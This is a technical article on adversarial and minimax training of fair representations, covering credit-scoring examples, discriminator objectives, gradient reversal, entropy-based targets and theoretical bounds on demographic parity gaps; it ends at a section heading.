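# Adversarial and minimax training for representations that are fair to sensitive attributes

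## What a fair representation is and where the two-player idea came from

Adversarial training for fair representations is a machine-learning technique for keeping a model's decisions independent of a characteristic such as sex, race or age (the *sensitive attribute*, S). One neural network turns the data about each person into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts the sensitive attribute from those numbers. The first network learns to make that prediction fail while keeping the information needed for the main task, such as estimating who will repay a loan. Computer scientists developed the method between 2013 and 2015, largely because simply deleting the sensitive column from the data does not work.

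A European bank's car loans show why. In *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) used about 79,000 loans that the bank issued between 2003 and 2009 to build a logistic regression, the kind of model banks use to estimate each applicant's risk of default. They built one version with gender and one without, since most developed countries forbid lenders to use it. Both versions included eleven other variables, among them income, occupation, marital status and the age of the car. Gender was a statistically significant predictor, with women defaulting less often than men (1.3% against 1.8%). But removing it did not change accuracy on the test loans, where both models had an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen defaulter got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good payer 89% of the time.

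The other columns had served as proxies for the missing gender column. When Andreeva and Matuszyk mapped the dependencies among their variables, they found direct links from gender to occupation, marital status and net income. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such proxies "redundant encodings" and call ignoring the sensitive column "fairness through unawareness". A lender could delete the proxies too, but when Andreeva and Matuszyk did so, accuracy fell significantly.

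Deleting the gender column changed who got a loan. Among unmarried applicants, with the cut-off set to reject 60% of them overall, the model with gender rejected 71% of the men and 45% of the women. The model without gender rejected 65% of the men and 54% of the women. The gap shrank from 26 points to 11, but more women were rejected, even though they were better payers than the men.

The amount of information about sex that remains after the sex column is removed varies, and one can measure it by training a model to predict sex from the other columns. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) did this for 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card clients and reached an AUC of up to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The higher scores came from models whose inputs included age and marital status, though the credit limit and the latest bill also carried some of the signal.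 The signal is too modest to identify a given client's sex reliably, but a model that scores thousands of people can still use it.

### The parts of the model and the two gaps

The alternative is to transform the data before anyone builds a decision rule on them. An *encoder* turns a person's data X into a vector Z, the *representation*, and later steps receive Z instead of X. A *task classifier* predicts the wanted label Y, such as repayment, from Z. A *discriminator*, which many papers call the adversary, predicts S from the same Z and trains jointly with the encoder. The representation is fair in the strict sense if Z is statistically independent of S, meaning that the vectors for men and for women have the same distribution.

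In practice most papers judge fairness by the decisions that come out at the end, and two measures recur. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an invented lender, with these results:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 60 approved | 8 of 40 approved |
| Women | 28 of 40 approved | 6 of 60 approved |

The lender approves 56% of the men and 34% of the women, so the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, is 22 percentage points. *Equalized odds* compares the groups separately among people who would repay and people who would default. The lender approves 80% of the men and 70% of the women who would repay (the true positive rates), and 20% of the men and 10% of the women who would default (the false positive rates). Equalized odds holds only if both differences are zero, and here each is 10 points. *Learning Adversarially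 Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds the two differences into a single distance, which would be 0.20 for this lender. A weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, compares the groups within only one outcome, usually repayment.

The two measures can conflict. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 60 men and 40 women who repay, which satisfies equalized odds but leaves a parity gap of 20 points. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often Y occurs. They also point out that a lender can easily satisfy parity while choosing badly within one group. For example, it could approve 50 men who would all repay and 50 women at random. The parity gap would be zero, but a man who would repay would have an 83% chance of a loan, while a woman who would repay would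 have only a 50% chance. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may also favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another so that the effects cancel in the overall rate, and that equal rates for men and women can coexist with unequal rates for smaller groups, such as married women over 40.

Parity also doesn't always help the group it is meant to help. Among the European bank's unmarried applicants, parity would have meant rejecting 60% of each sex, which is worse for women than either of the two models. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online lender. The lender's model excludes gender and race, and it overestimated the risk of lending to women, whose loans returned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for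 men's. Including gender and race in the model would correct such errors, whereas a fair representation erases that information. "Fair" in "fair representation" therefore has a narrow, technical meaning that may or may not suit a given lender.

### A game with a saddle point

Ordinary training adjusts all of a model's parameters to make one loss small. With a discriminator in the picture, two sets of parameters act on the same quantity in opposite directions:

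E = (error of the task classifier) − λ × (error of the discriminator)

The encoder and the task classifier minimize E by predicting Y well and by producing vectors from which the discriminator predicts S badly. The discriminator maximizes E, which it can only do by predicting S well because its error enters with a minus sign. The number λ, the *fairness strength*, sets the weight of the second term. At λ = 0, the discriminator has no effect on the encoder.

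In a *minimax problem*, one player minimises what the other maximises. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks explains that this setting is more naturally described as a game than as an optimisation problem, because each player's cost depends on parameters that only the other player controls. An encoder that defeats the current discriminator may do badly after the discriminator is updated, and training usually alternates between the two networks.

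The solution to such a game is a *saddle point*, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by moving alone. A simple example is f(x, y) = x² − y², where one player picks x to make f small and the other picks y to make it large. At x = 0, y = 0, the first player can only raise f by moving, and the second can only lower it. The surface is shaped like a saddle there, curving up along x and down along y. In the fairness game, the desired saddle point is one at which even the best discriminator can only guess the sensitive attribute. An encoder could achieve this by giving everybody the same vector, as Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. That vector would be useless, so E includes a task term to exclude it.

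### From prototypes to adversaries

The first learned fair representations were trained without a second player. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes each person by their closeness to a small set of K *prototypes*, which are points in the same space as the data. The representation is a list of K probabilities, larger for nearer prototypes. To make it fair, the training loss includes the absolute difference between the protected group's average probability for each prototype and everyone else's, summed over the prototypes. Two other terms measure how well the original data can be recovered and how well Y is predicted. Because the final prediction is a weighted sum of the K probabilities, two groups with the same average probabilities also have the same average prediction.

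One of their test cases was the Adult dataset, which many later experiments also use. It contains census records of 45,222 people, with 14 attributes each. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the usual sensitive attribute is gender.

The second player came from work on generating images. In a generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, a generator makes artificial samples out of random noise while a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives a sample x the value

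D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

which equals ½ everywhere exactly when the two distributions coincide. Put men and women (in equal numbers) in the place of real and generated samples, and vectors z in the place of images, and the formula carries over: the best discriminator is stuck at ½ exactly when both groups have the same distribution of representations. The result concerns the *best* discriminator, among all functions whatever. A real network of limited size may be stuck at ½ for other reasons.

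Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, applied the discriminator to vectors inside a classifier instead of to finished images. They were working on domain adaptation, which uses labels for one kind of data (synthetic images, for example) to train a classifier that also works on another, unlabeled kind (real photographs). They trained an encoder so that a "domain classifier" could not tell which kind of image a vector came from. Their objective is the E given above, with the domain in the role of S, and they described its solution as a saddle point. They used a classifier because comparing two clouds of high-dimensional vectors is hard, especially when the clouds keep shifting during training, and a well-trained classifier's error is one estimate of how far apart they are. Ganin and a larger group of co-authors presented the method again in *Domain-Adversarial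 Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the version that Edwards and Storkey name as their inspiration.

Edwards and Storkey replaced the domains with demographic groups. They trace the general idea to a 1991 report by Jürgen Schmidhuber on codes whose parts cannot predict one another. Their loss has separately weighted terms for the task, for reconstructing the input, and for the discriminator. They compared the method with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes on Adult and on US hospital records in which race was the sensitive attribute. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five splits of the data, and scored the results by accuracy minus t times the parity gap. The adversarial method scored higher on both datasets at every value of t they tried, but the difference was not always statistically significant. On the hospital data, it was significant only up to a t of about 2.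 Five splits is not many, but both methods got the same amount of tuning.

### Why anyone would want the second player

One attraction of fair representations, with or without a discriminator, is that they are meant to provide fairness even when nobody knows in advance what tasks users will have. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party that builds the representation and vendors who then train whatever they like on it. Madras and colleagues describe a similar arrangement between a data owner and two kinds of vendor, an "indifferent" one that cares only about accuracy and an "adversarial" one that sets out to discriminate. The thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) expresses the hope that, given a fair representation, one can train any predictor on it without worrying about adding unfairness.

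If Z is independent of S, then so is anything computed from Z alone, and every vendor's decisions satisfy demographic parity. This holds only if the vendor uses no other data about the same people. Independence of Z and S also doesn't guarantee equalized odds, for which Madras and colleagues compare the groups separately within each value of Y. A representation made that way depends on the label used in training, so a vendor with a different label gets no guarantee of equalized odds. Independence also has to be nearly complete. The survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) stresses that the benefit depends critically on how thoroughly the links between the representation and the protected attribute have been removed, which is difficult for regulators to certify.

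Early evidence that a fair representation could be reused for other tasks was encouraging but thin, since it covered only one extra task on the same people. Zemel and colleagues removed age from the Adult dataset, trained a representation to predict income, and then used it to predict age. Compared with a linear model on the original inputs, accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the difference between the sexes in positive predictions fell by more than 97%.

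The discriminator is also meant to provide a measure of unfairness that the system learns, rather than one that a researcher fixes by hand. Comparing group averages was enough for Zemel and colleagues because their classifier was linear in the prototypes, but a downstream neural network can exploit many other differences between groups. Suppose one coordinate of Z is 0 for every man, and for women is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The averages are identical, but the coordinate's absolute value distinguishes the sexes without error. A discriminator with a hidden layer can learn to detect this, and if the encoder then hides the information elsewhere in Z, the discriminator can learn to find it there with further training. Edwards and Storkey call this an "adaptive measure of dependence". They wrote that it was not yet clear when an adversary would be a better choice than the variational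 fair autoencoder, a rival method from the same year that used a fixed kernel-based distance between the groups.

A learned measure also depends on how well the discriminator was trained. If the discriminator predicts the sensitive attribute no better than chance, the information may be gone, or this particular network may have failed to detect it. Madras and colleagues see this as a practical danger to the data owner, who will underestimate what a hostile vendor could do with the same vectors if the discriminator is too weak.

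## How the discriminator and the classifier are trained against each other

Gradient descent needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with a network's weights. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A discriminator that gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 when the person is a woman has a loss of 0.11 for her. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. With both losses averaged over people, the objective E becomes

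E = L_task(encoder, task classifier) − λ × L_disc(encoder, discriminator)

The brackets show which networks' weights affect each loss. Only the encoder's weights affect both, so any conflict between accuracy and fairness shows up in its updates.

### One round of training

Each round starts with a minibatch, a small random sample of people whose X, Y and S are all known. The encoder turns each X into a vector Z, from which the task classifier computes a probability for Y and the discriminator computes a probability for S. A small update to the discriminator's weights then lowers L_disc while the encoder stays fixed. Next, with the discriminator fixed, the task classifier is updated to lower L_task, and the encoder is updated to lower L_task − λ × L_disc, which favors a lower task loss and a higher discriminator loss.

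```
choose fairness strength λ, step sizes a and b, and k
start all weights at small random values

repeat until the stopping rule is met:

    repeat k times:                      # discriminator's turn
        draw a minibatch of (X, S)
        Z      = encoder(X)              # encoder fixed
        L_disc = cross_entropy(discriminator(Z), S)
        w_disc = w_disc − b · gradient of L_disc

    draw a minibatch of (X, Y, S)        # encoder's and classifier's turn
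    Z      = encoder(X)
    L_task = cross_entropy(task_classifier(Z), Y)
    L_disc = cross_entropy(discriminator(Z), S)    # discriminator fixed
    w_task = w_task − a · gradient of L_task
    w_enc  = w_enc  − a · (gradient of L_task − λ · gradient of L_disc)

keep the encoder and task classifier, discard the discriminator
```

For example, an encoder might represent a woman who repaid her loan with a Z that is a single number, z = 0.5. The task classifier gives repayment a probability of σ(z) = 0.62, where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The discriminator gives "woman" a probability of σ(2z) = 0.73. Raising z slightly would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.38 per unit and the discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.54. At λ = 1 the second effect outweighs the first, so the encoder's step lowers z, which makes the woman harder to identify and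 the prediction that she will repay less confident. At λ = 0.5 the step raises z instead, and the two effects balance at λ = 0.70. A real encoder has many coordinates, and some changes to Z may help the task without helping the discriminator.

### Alternating steps and gradient reversal

Madras and colleagues alternate single training steps between the two sides, starting with the encoder's side. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) uses the same order to learn rules that assign each person to one of several treatments. It gives each side its own copy of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

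The encoder's gradient is only as informative as the current discriminator, which is a reason to let the discriminator take several steps (k > 1) for each encoder step. The original algorithm for generative adversarial networks allowed this, though Goodfellow and colleagues set k to 1 in their experiments to save computation. A larger step size for the discriminator can also keep it ahead of the encoder, with less computation than extra steps. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026), a model that detects glaucoma, and *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) both make the discriminator's step size five times the encoder's.

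One can also update all the networks at once. Ganin and Lempitsky did this with a *gradient reversal layer*, which sits between the encoder and the discriminator and has no weights of its own. In the forward pass, it copies Z unchanged. In the backward pass, which computes gradients from the losses back to the input, it multiplies the gradient of L_disc by −λ before passing it to the encoder. The discriminator's weights still receive the ordinary gradient, so they learn to predict S. A standard program that minimises L_task + L_disc can then update both sides in a single pass. Without the reversal, the same program would train the encoder to make the groups easier to tell apart, because that also lowers L_disc.

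The gradient reversal layer is not a true mathematical function, because a function that returns its input has a derivative of 1, not −λ. Ganin and Lempitsky call it a "pseudo-function" defined by two incompatible equations. It is a trick that makes existing software perform the right updates.

The position of λ affects how fast the discriminator learns. In the 2014 version, λ is inside the reversal layer, and the discriminator learns at full speed whatever its value. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* instead has the layer multiply by −1 and uses λ to scale the discriminator's whole loss. With plain gradient descent, a λ of 0.01 then also makes the discriminator's steps a hundred times smaller, so it may fail to predict S only because it has hardly learned anything. Taken literally, the objective printed in that longer paper also flips the sign twice, because it contains the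 reversal layer and subtracts the discriminator's loss. The 2014 paper adds the loss, as the method requires.

There is some evidence that one pass works as well as several. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a related game between an encoder and a pair of classifiers. Its original training procedure had three steps per round, with a tunable number of encoder updates. A single pass through a gradient reversal layer performed equally well at labelling the parts of images, trained faster and had one fewer setting to tune. However, domain adaptation aims for accuracy on new images and does not require anyone to verify that the information has been removed.

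Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019) applied the gradient reversal layer to fairness in *One-Network Adversarial Fairness*. They start from an existing classifier, insert one hidden layer just below its output, and attach a second output that predicts the sensitive attribute S through gradient reversal. They hoped that using one network with two outputs would avoid some of the difficulty of training two networks against each other.

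### A discriminator that sees only the prediction

The discriminator can take the model's prediction as input instead of the representation. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) uses this approach. For demographic parity, the prediction is the discriminator's only input. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label Y, and for equal opportunity, it trains only on people with the relevant label. The prediction here is the model's output probability, not the final yes or no, because gradients cannot pass through a hard cut-off.

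They also changed the update. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and h the gradient of the discriminator's loss, both with respect to the weights W of the predicting model. The plain update moves W against g − λh. Zhang and colleagues move it against

g − proj_h(g) − λh

where proj_h(g) = (g·h / h·h) h is the part of g that points along h. (They write α for λ.) The subtraction leaves only the part of the task gradient that is perpendicular to h, so to a first approximation the task step has no effect on the discriminator's loss.

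Suppose the model has two weights, with g = (1, 2), h = (1, 0), λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01. The plain update moves the weights against (0.5, 2). The task loss falls by about 0.045, but the discriminator's loss also falls, by 0.005, so the step makes S easier to predict despite its fairness term. With the projection, the weights move against (−0.5, 2). The task loss falls by 0.035 and the discriminator's loss rises by 0.005. A λ above 1 would also prevent the problem here, but that threshold changes at every step, while the projection works for any positive λ.

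Zhang and colleagues point out that the projection is not enough without the last term, because the model would never act against the discriminator, and noise in the minibatch gradients would probably end up helping it. The formula also implies that when part of the task gradient would make S harder to predict, the projection removes that part too.

The same paper illustrates this training with a small artificial dataset. Each person has a sensitive attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a hidden quantity v, which is r plus random noise. The model sees r and u, a noisy measurement of v, and must predict whether a second noisy measurement of v is above zero. Ordinary logistic regression learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r). Deleting r from the inputs would not have made the prediction independent of r, because u is on average one unit higher where r = 1. With the discriminator, the model learned roughly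 σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u, since u − r has the same distribution in both groups. This correction requires r as an input, which the law may forbid a lender to use.

Equalized odds was harder to train. On the Adult census data, the method often got stuck at models closer to demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues got better results by increasing λ in proportion to the square root of the step number t and shrinking the predicting model's step size in proportion to 1/t, so that the product of the two still goes to zero. They also designed the discriminator by hand, with an adjustable factor that can push the predicted probability towards 0 or 1. This lets the discriminator respond to the decision as well as the score behind it. They still describe adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy", and say that the wrong settings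 make it diverge quickly.

Madras and colleagues argue for giving the discriminator the representation Z rather than the prediction, because this makes the discriminator strictly more powerful. The prediction is computed from Z, so a sufficiently flexible discriminator can learn from Z anything it could learn from the prediction. In practice, training against a discriminator that receives only one prediction also doesn't remove sensitive information in Z that the prediction doesn't use, so a vendor who trains a different model on Z can still find the sensitive attribute there.

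Chen and colleagues choose the last hidden layer for a different reason. With K treatments, their network outputs only K − 1 numbers, and they expect a higher-dimensional layer to make it easier to remove sensitive information without losing the information needed for the decision. They also add a fixed penalty to the loss, the average squared covariance between each output and S, which pulls the two groups' average outputs together. This penalty is a safeguard in case adversarial training becomes unstable.

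A method that works on predictions can be applied to a finished model. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, leave the original model unchanged and train a second one, the "adjuster", whose output is added to the first model's score. One term of the adjuster's loss penalizes departures from the original predictions, and the other penalizes unfairness and can come from a discriminator. The loss doesn't use the true labels, so a lender could adjust a proprietary scoring model without access to its training labels. For ordinary linear regression with a convex fairness loss, Eberhard and colleagues prove that the adjusted model is the same as the one joint training would have produced.

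### Objectives for parity and for equalized odds

Cross-entropy has a drawback as a fairness score. If 90% of the applicants are men, a discriminator that answers "man" every time is right 90% of the time without having learned anything from Z. Madras and colleagues therefore average within each group first. Code men as 0 and women as 1, and let h(Z) be the discriminator's output between 0 and 1. For demographic parity its score is

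A_DP = 1 − (average of |h(Z) − S| among men) − (average of |h(Z) − S| among women)

The discriminator maximises this score and the encoder minimises it. A discriminator that is always right scores 1. One that always outputs ½ scores 0, as does one that always outputs "man", because it is right for every man and wrong for every woman. The full objective is the sum of the task loss, an optional term for reconstructing the original data, and this score multiplied by a weight that plays the role of λ.

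The score is on the same scale as the parity gap. The invented lender approved 56% of men and 34% of women. A discriminator that is given only those decisions could predict "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone rejected. It would misclassify 44% of the men and 34% of the women, so its score would be 1 − 0.44 − 0.34 = 0.22, which is the lender's parity gap.

For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues average within four cells, one for each combination of S and Y:

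A_EO = 2 − (sum of the averages of |h(Z, Y) − S| over the four cells)

The same lender approves 80% of the men and 70% of the women who would repay, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women who would default. The same rule, which guesses "man" if the applicant is approved, has error rates of 0.20 for men and 0.70 for women among those who would repay, and 0.80 for men and 0.10 for women among those who would default. The error rates add up to 1.80, so the score is 2 − 1.80 = 0.20, which is the sum of the two differences in approval rates.

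Here the discriminator also receives Y, because without it the discriminator can miss a violation of equalized odds. Suppose the lender in the example now approves 10% of the men and 20% of the women who would default, with everything else the same. Men now have the advantage among people who would repay, and women among people who would default. A discriminator that receives only the decision has to use one rule for everybody. If it predicts "man" for everyone approved, its error rates are 0.20, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20, which add up to 2.00, so it scores zero despite the violation. A discriminator that also receives Y can predict "man" for approved applicants who repay and "woman" for approved applicants who default, which gives a score of 0.20 again.

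Averaging by cell also means that Y alone cannot improve the discriminator's score. Men may repay more often than women, but for any given value of Y, a fixed guess is right for one sex and wrong for the other. A lender who predicted every outcome correctly would therefore give the discriminator a score of zero. Y is needed only during training, because the discriminator is not used when the encoder processes new applicants, whose outcomes are still unknown.

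Adel and colleagues approach error rates differently, weighting each person's discriminator loss by the task classifier's error for that person. The loss therefore counts mainly for people the classifier gets wrong. The method needs no extra input, but the weights change as the classifier learns.

### Making the discriminator unsure instead of wrong

In all these versions the encoder increases the discriminator's error, which does not necessarily remove the sensitive information. A discriminator that labels every man a woman and every woman a man has the largest possible error, yet anyone could recover each person's sex by reversing its answers. An encoder that maximises cross-entropy will push the discriminator past random guessing and towards this reversal, because the loss rises from 0.69 to 4.61 as the discriminator's probability for the right answer falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

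This cannot happen with a fully trained discriminator, because it would reverse its predictions and do at least as well as chance. It happens when the discriminator lags behind the encoder, as real ones do.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, give the encoder a different target: the discriminator's uncertainty, measured by entropy. The discriminator still minimises its own cross-entropy. The encoder and task classifier minimise

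L_task + λ × KL(q ‖ U)

where q is the discriminator's distribution over the possible values of S, U gives every value the same probability, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when q equals U. With two groups the best outcome for the encoder is a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 is as bad as 0.99. The two sides no longer pull the same quantity in opposite directions, so the game isn't zero-sum.

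With more than two groups, the discriminator's error can fail to reveal a leak even when the error isn't extreme. In an example from the paper, S has three values and the first is correct. One discriminator outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and another outputs (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Both have the same cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct value, but the first output partly rules out the second value. An encoder that only lowers the probability of the correct value can therefore make the discriminator more certain about the other values, and an attacker may be able to use that pattern.

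The entropy target also lets the encoder learn from people whose sensitive attribute is unknown, because its formula does not contain S. The discriminator still needs some people whose attribute is known.

Unequal group sizes change the discriminator output that the encoder should aim for. If two-thirds of the people are men, a well-trained discriminator that cannot infer sex from Z outputs 0.67 for everyone, not 0.5. The encoder cannot raise the average entropy of these outputs by leaking information, because entropy is a concave function and the outputs have to average 0.67, so their average entropy is highest when they are all the same. This argument again assumes that the discriminator stays well trained as the encoder changes.

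The benefit of the entropy target seems to depend on the number of groups. Roy and Boddeti froze encoders trained with each target and trained a new classifier on each encoder to recover S. On artificial points drawn from four bell-shaped clusters, with colour as the attribute to hide, the classifier was right 70% of the time with the usual target and 63% with the entropy target. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) lists results for both targets on other data. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes to hide, the attacker's accuracy was 80% with the usual target and 16% with the entropy target, where guessing gives 1%. On German credit records with a two-valued attribute, it was 80% with both targets.

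Newer systems use the same idea in other forms. In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026), the encoder minimises −log(d) − log(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output. This loss is smallest at d = 0.5 and grows without limit as d approaches 0 or 1. The paper adds the parity gap in the predictions as a separate penalty, and a rule based on Adam adjusts the weights of the three loss terms during training according to each term's share of the total.

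### More players and more attributes

Klein and Nabi also extend the game to five players. Their encoder splits its output into a target part, which later users receive, and a residual part, which they discard after training. One predictor learns the task from the target part, and another learns S from the residual part. Two discriminators predict S from the target part and the task label from the residual part, and the encoder learns to make both uncertain. The residual part can therefore hold the sensitive information, which the encoder in the basic game can only destroy. Training has two phases, and the discriminators join only in the second, so that they start on vectors that already carry useful information.

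Klein and Nabi also add "focal entropy" for attributes with many values, such as the identity of a face. A discriminator might be uncertain among all identities on average and still separate two people who look alike. They therefore split the values into those most similar to the person at hand and the rest, and maximise the entropy within each set. The similar set has 5 members on CIFAR-100 and 16 on a collection of celebrity faces. For the fairness datasets they put all values into one set, so focal entropy for an attribute such as sex is the same as ordinary entropy.

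*Stride-Net* (2026), a model for diagnosing chest X-rays, also combines an ordinary classifier for S with an adversarial one, but both take the same vector, Z, as input. Its total loss includes the ordinary classifier's error, which falls when Z carries more information about S. Unless the training code stops the gradient of that error before it reaches the encoder, the ordinary classifier trains the encoder to keep information about S in Z, while the adversarial one trains it to remove that information. The result then depends on how the two classifiers are weighted in the total loss.

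Elhabebe and colleagues handle race, gender, ethnicity and language at once, whereas earlier models of this type needed a separate training run for each. Their discriminator is a single network with three hidden layers that all four attributes share, followed by one small output layer, or *head*, per attribute. Adding another attribute therefore requires only another small head. The discriminator minimises the sum of the four cross-entropies, and the image encoder maximises it.

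However, separate heads can miss combinations of attributes. In a dataset with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, a coordinate of Z could be 1 for Black women and white men and 0 for the other two groups. Half of the people of each race and half of each gender would then have a 1, so neither the race head nor the gender head could use the coordinate to do better than chance. A decision rule built on that coordinate could still approve every Black woman and reject every Black man.

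## What the theory guarantees when the discriminator fails, and what accuracy it costs

A data owner who releases Z wants to know about every model vendors might later train on it, but training only shows how well one discriminator did. That discriminator's performance is most clearly linked to those later models when it is the best possible discriminator, so the theory starts by assuming it is.

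### What the best discriminator measures

If p is the share of women among the people the encoder maps to the same vector z, and the discriminator outputs q as the probability of "woman", its average cross-entropy on these people is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. With 70% women, the average cross-entropy is 0.61 for an output of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0.76 for an overconfident 0.9. The best discriminator therefore outputs the true share of women at every z.

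Its loss at z is then the entropy of S among people with that vector. Averaging over all vectors gives the conditional entropy H(S|Z), which is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows Z:

smallest L_disc = H(S|Z) = H(S) − I(Z;S)

H(S), the uncertainty about S before seeing Z, depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the encoder cannot change it. An encoder that raises the best discriminator's loss therefore lowers I(Z;S), the *mutual information* between Z and S, by the same amount. The mutual information is zero exactly when Z and S are independent.

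*Generating Fair Universal Representations Using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2022) derives this result as one case in a family of loss functions. In the paper's setting, the data owner does not know the later tasks, so a limit on how far the representation may depart from the original data replaces the task loss. The guarantee holds for later tasks because, by the data-processing inequality, no computation on Z can yield more information about S than Z contains.

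It is hard to tell from the log loss how much unfairness remains. With two groups of equal size, predicting 50% for each group gives a loss of 0.693. If the best possible discriminator has a loss of 0.688, the representation contains only 0.005 nats of information about the group (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), and on a plot of the training run the discriminator would look like it had failed. Yet 0.005 nats is enough for a later classifier to approve 55% of men and 45% of women.

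### A cap on the parity gap

*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the discriminator's accuracy on men and its accuracy on women, has a more direct meaning. Madras and colleagues prove that it limits the demographic parity gap of every later yes-or-no classifier. Their proof uses the rule from the lender example, guessing "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone rejected. If a vendor approves a share a of the men and a smaller share b of the women, the rule is right for a of the men and 1 − b of the women, so its balanced accuracy is

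(a + 1 − b) / 2 = ½ + (a − b) / 2

The gap a − b is therefore twice the rule's balanced accuracy, minus 1. The best discriminator does at least as well as this rule, which gives

parity gap ≤ 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1

If the best discriminator has a balanced accuracy of 0.55, the two groups' approval rates can differ by at most 0.10. A vendor that approves 60% of the men must therefore approve at least 50% of the women, regardless of what it predicts or how it trained its model. This limit is exact because a hostile vendor could reach it by using the best discriminator as its decision rule.

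The same argument works for equalized odds when applied separately to people who would repay and people who would default. If the best balanced accuracies in the two groups are 0.55 and 0.53, the differences in true and false positive rates add up to at most 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. This cap holds only for the label that defined the two groups.

Ordinary accuracy does not give such a cap. Imagine that 90% of the applicants are men, and that one coordinate of Z is 1 for half of the women and a tenth of the men. Even among people with a 1, men are the majority, so the most accurate discriminator predicts "man" every time, as it would if Z contained no information about sex. Yet a lender that rejects everyone with a 1 has a parity gap of 40 points. Kairouz and colleagues include the plain error rate among the losses they claim enforce parity, but this example shows that it does not when the groups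 differ in size.

### What a limited discriminator can detect

A real discriminator searches a limited class of functions and learns from a finite sample. Its log loss on fresh data is on average no lower than H(S|Z), so H(S) minus that loss gives only a lower bound on the leak, while the data owner needs an upper bound. Balanced accuracy has the same limitation. If a trained discriminator's true balanced accuracy is 0.55, some vendor can produce a gap of at least 0.10, and a better-equipped vendor may produce a much larger one.

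The *integral probability metric* (IPM) makes the role of the function class explicit. For a class F of functions, it is

IPM = largest value, over all f in F, of |average of f(Z) among men − average of f(Z) among women|

Recall the coordinate that is 0 for every man, and −1 or +1 with equal chance for women. The distance between the two groups depends entirely on which functions are in the class:

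| Functions in the class | What the IPM measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a slope of at most 1 | Distance between the two averages | 0 |
| Smooth functions built from a Gaussian kernel of width 1, with norm at most 1 | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.60 |
| All functions with values between 0 and 1 | Largest parity gap of any classifier | 1 |

An integral probability metric (IPM) bounds the gap between groups for any vendor whose classifier belongs to the metric's function class. A small class therefore protects only against vendors with simple models, but one can search it thoroughly and estimate the metric from less data. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (2022) deliberately uses a small class, whose functions have a fixed number of parameters, because measures defined for a whole population cause problems when computed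 from a sample. With many subgroups, the maximising player must also choose which people to compare.

With a Gaussian kernel, an MMD of exactly zero means that the two distributions are the same, but a small MMD does not guarantee a small gap, because a vendor's classifier may have a norm far above 1. In a health-insurance experiment by Madras and colleagues, one model's MMD was about 1/300 that of a model with no fairness term, yet a new network recovered the patients' age group equally well from either model's representations.

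A fixed list of tests cannot rule out every difference between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups differ and a finite list of test functions all show equal averages, some other function still shows a difference. They construct this function directly, as the one with the largest difference in the kernel class. Small tolerances also add up. If 25 orthogonal tests each pass to within 0.02, and the MMD is above √25 × 0.02 = 0.10, the list is still missing a violation.

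The theorem describes the worst case, and results on real data can be better. On COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants with records of who reoffended, two well-chosen tests left a difference between Black and white defendants too small to measure. Unlike a fixed list of tests, a discriminator adapts to the encoder, but its architecture still limits which differences it can detect.

### Testing a representation before release

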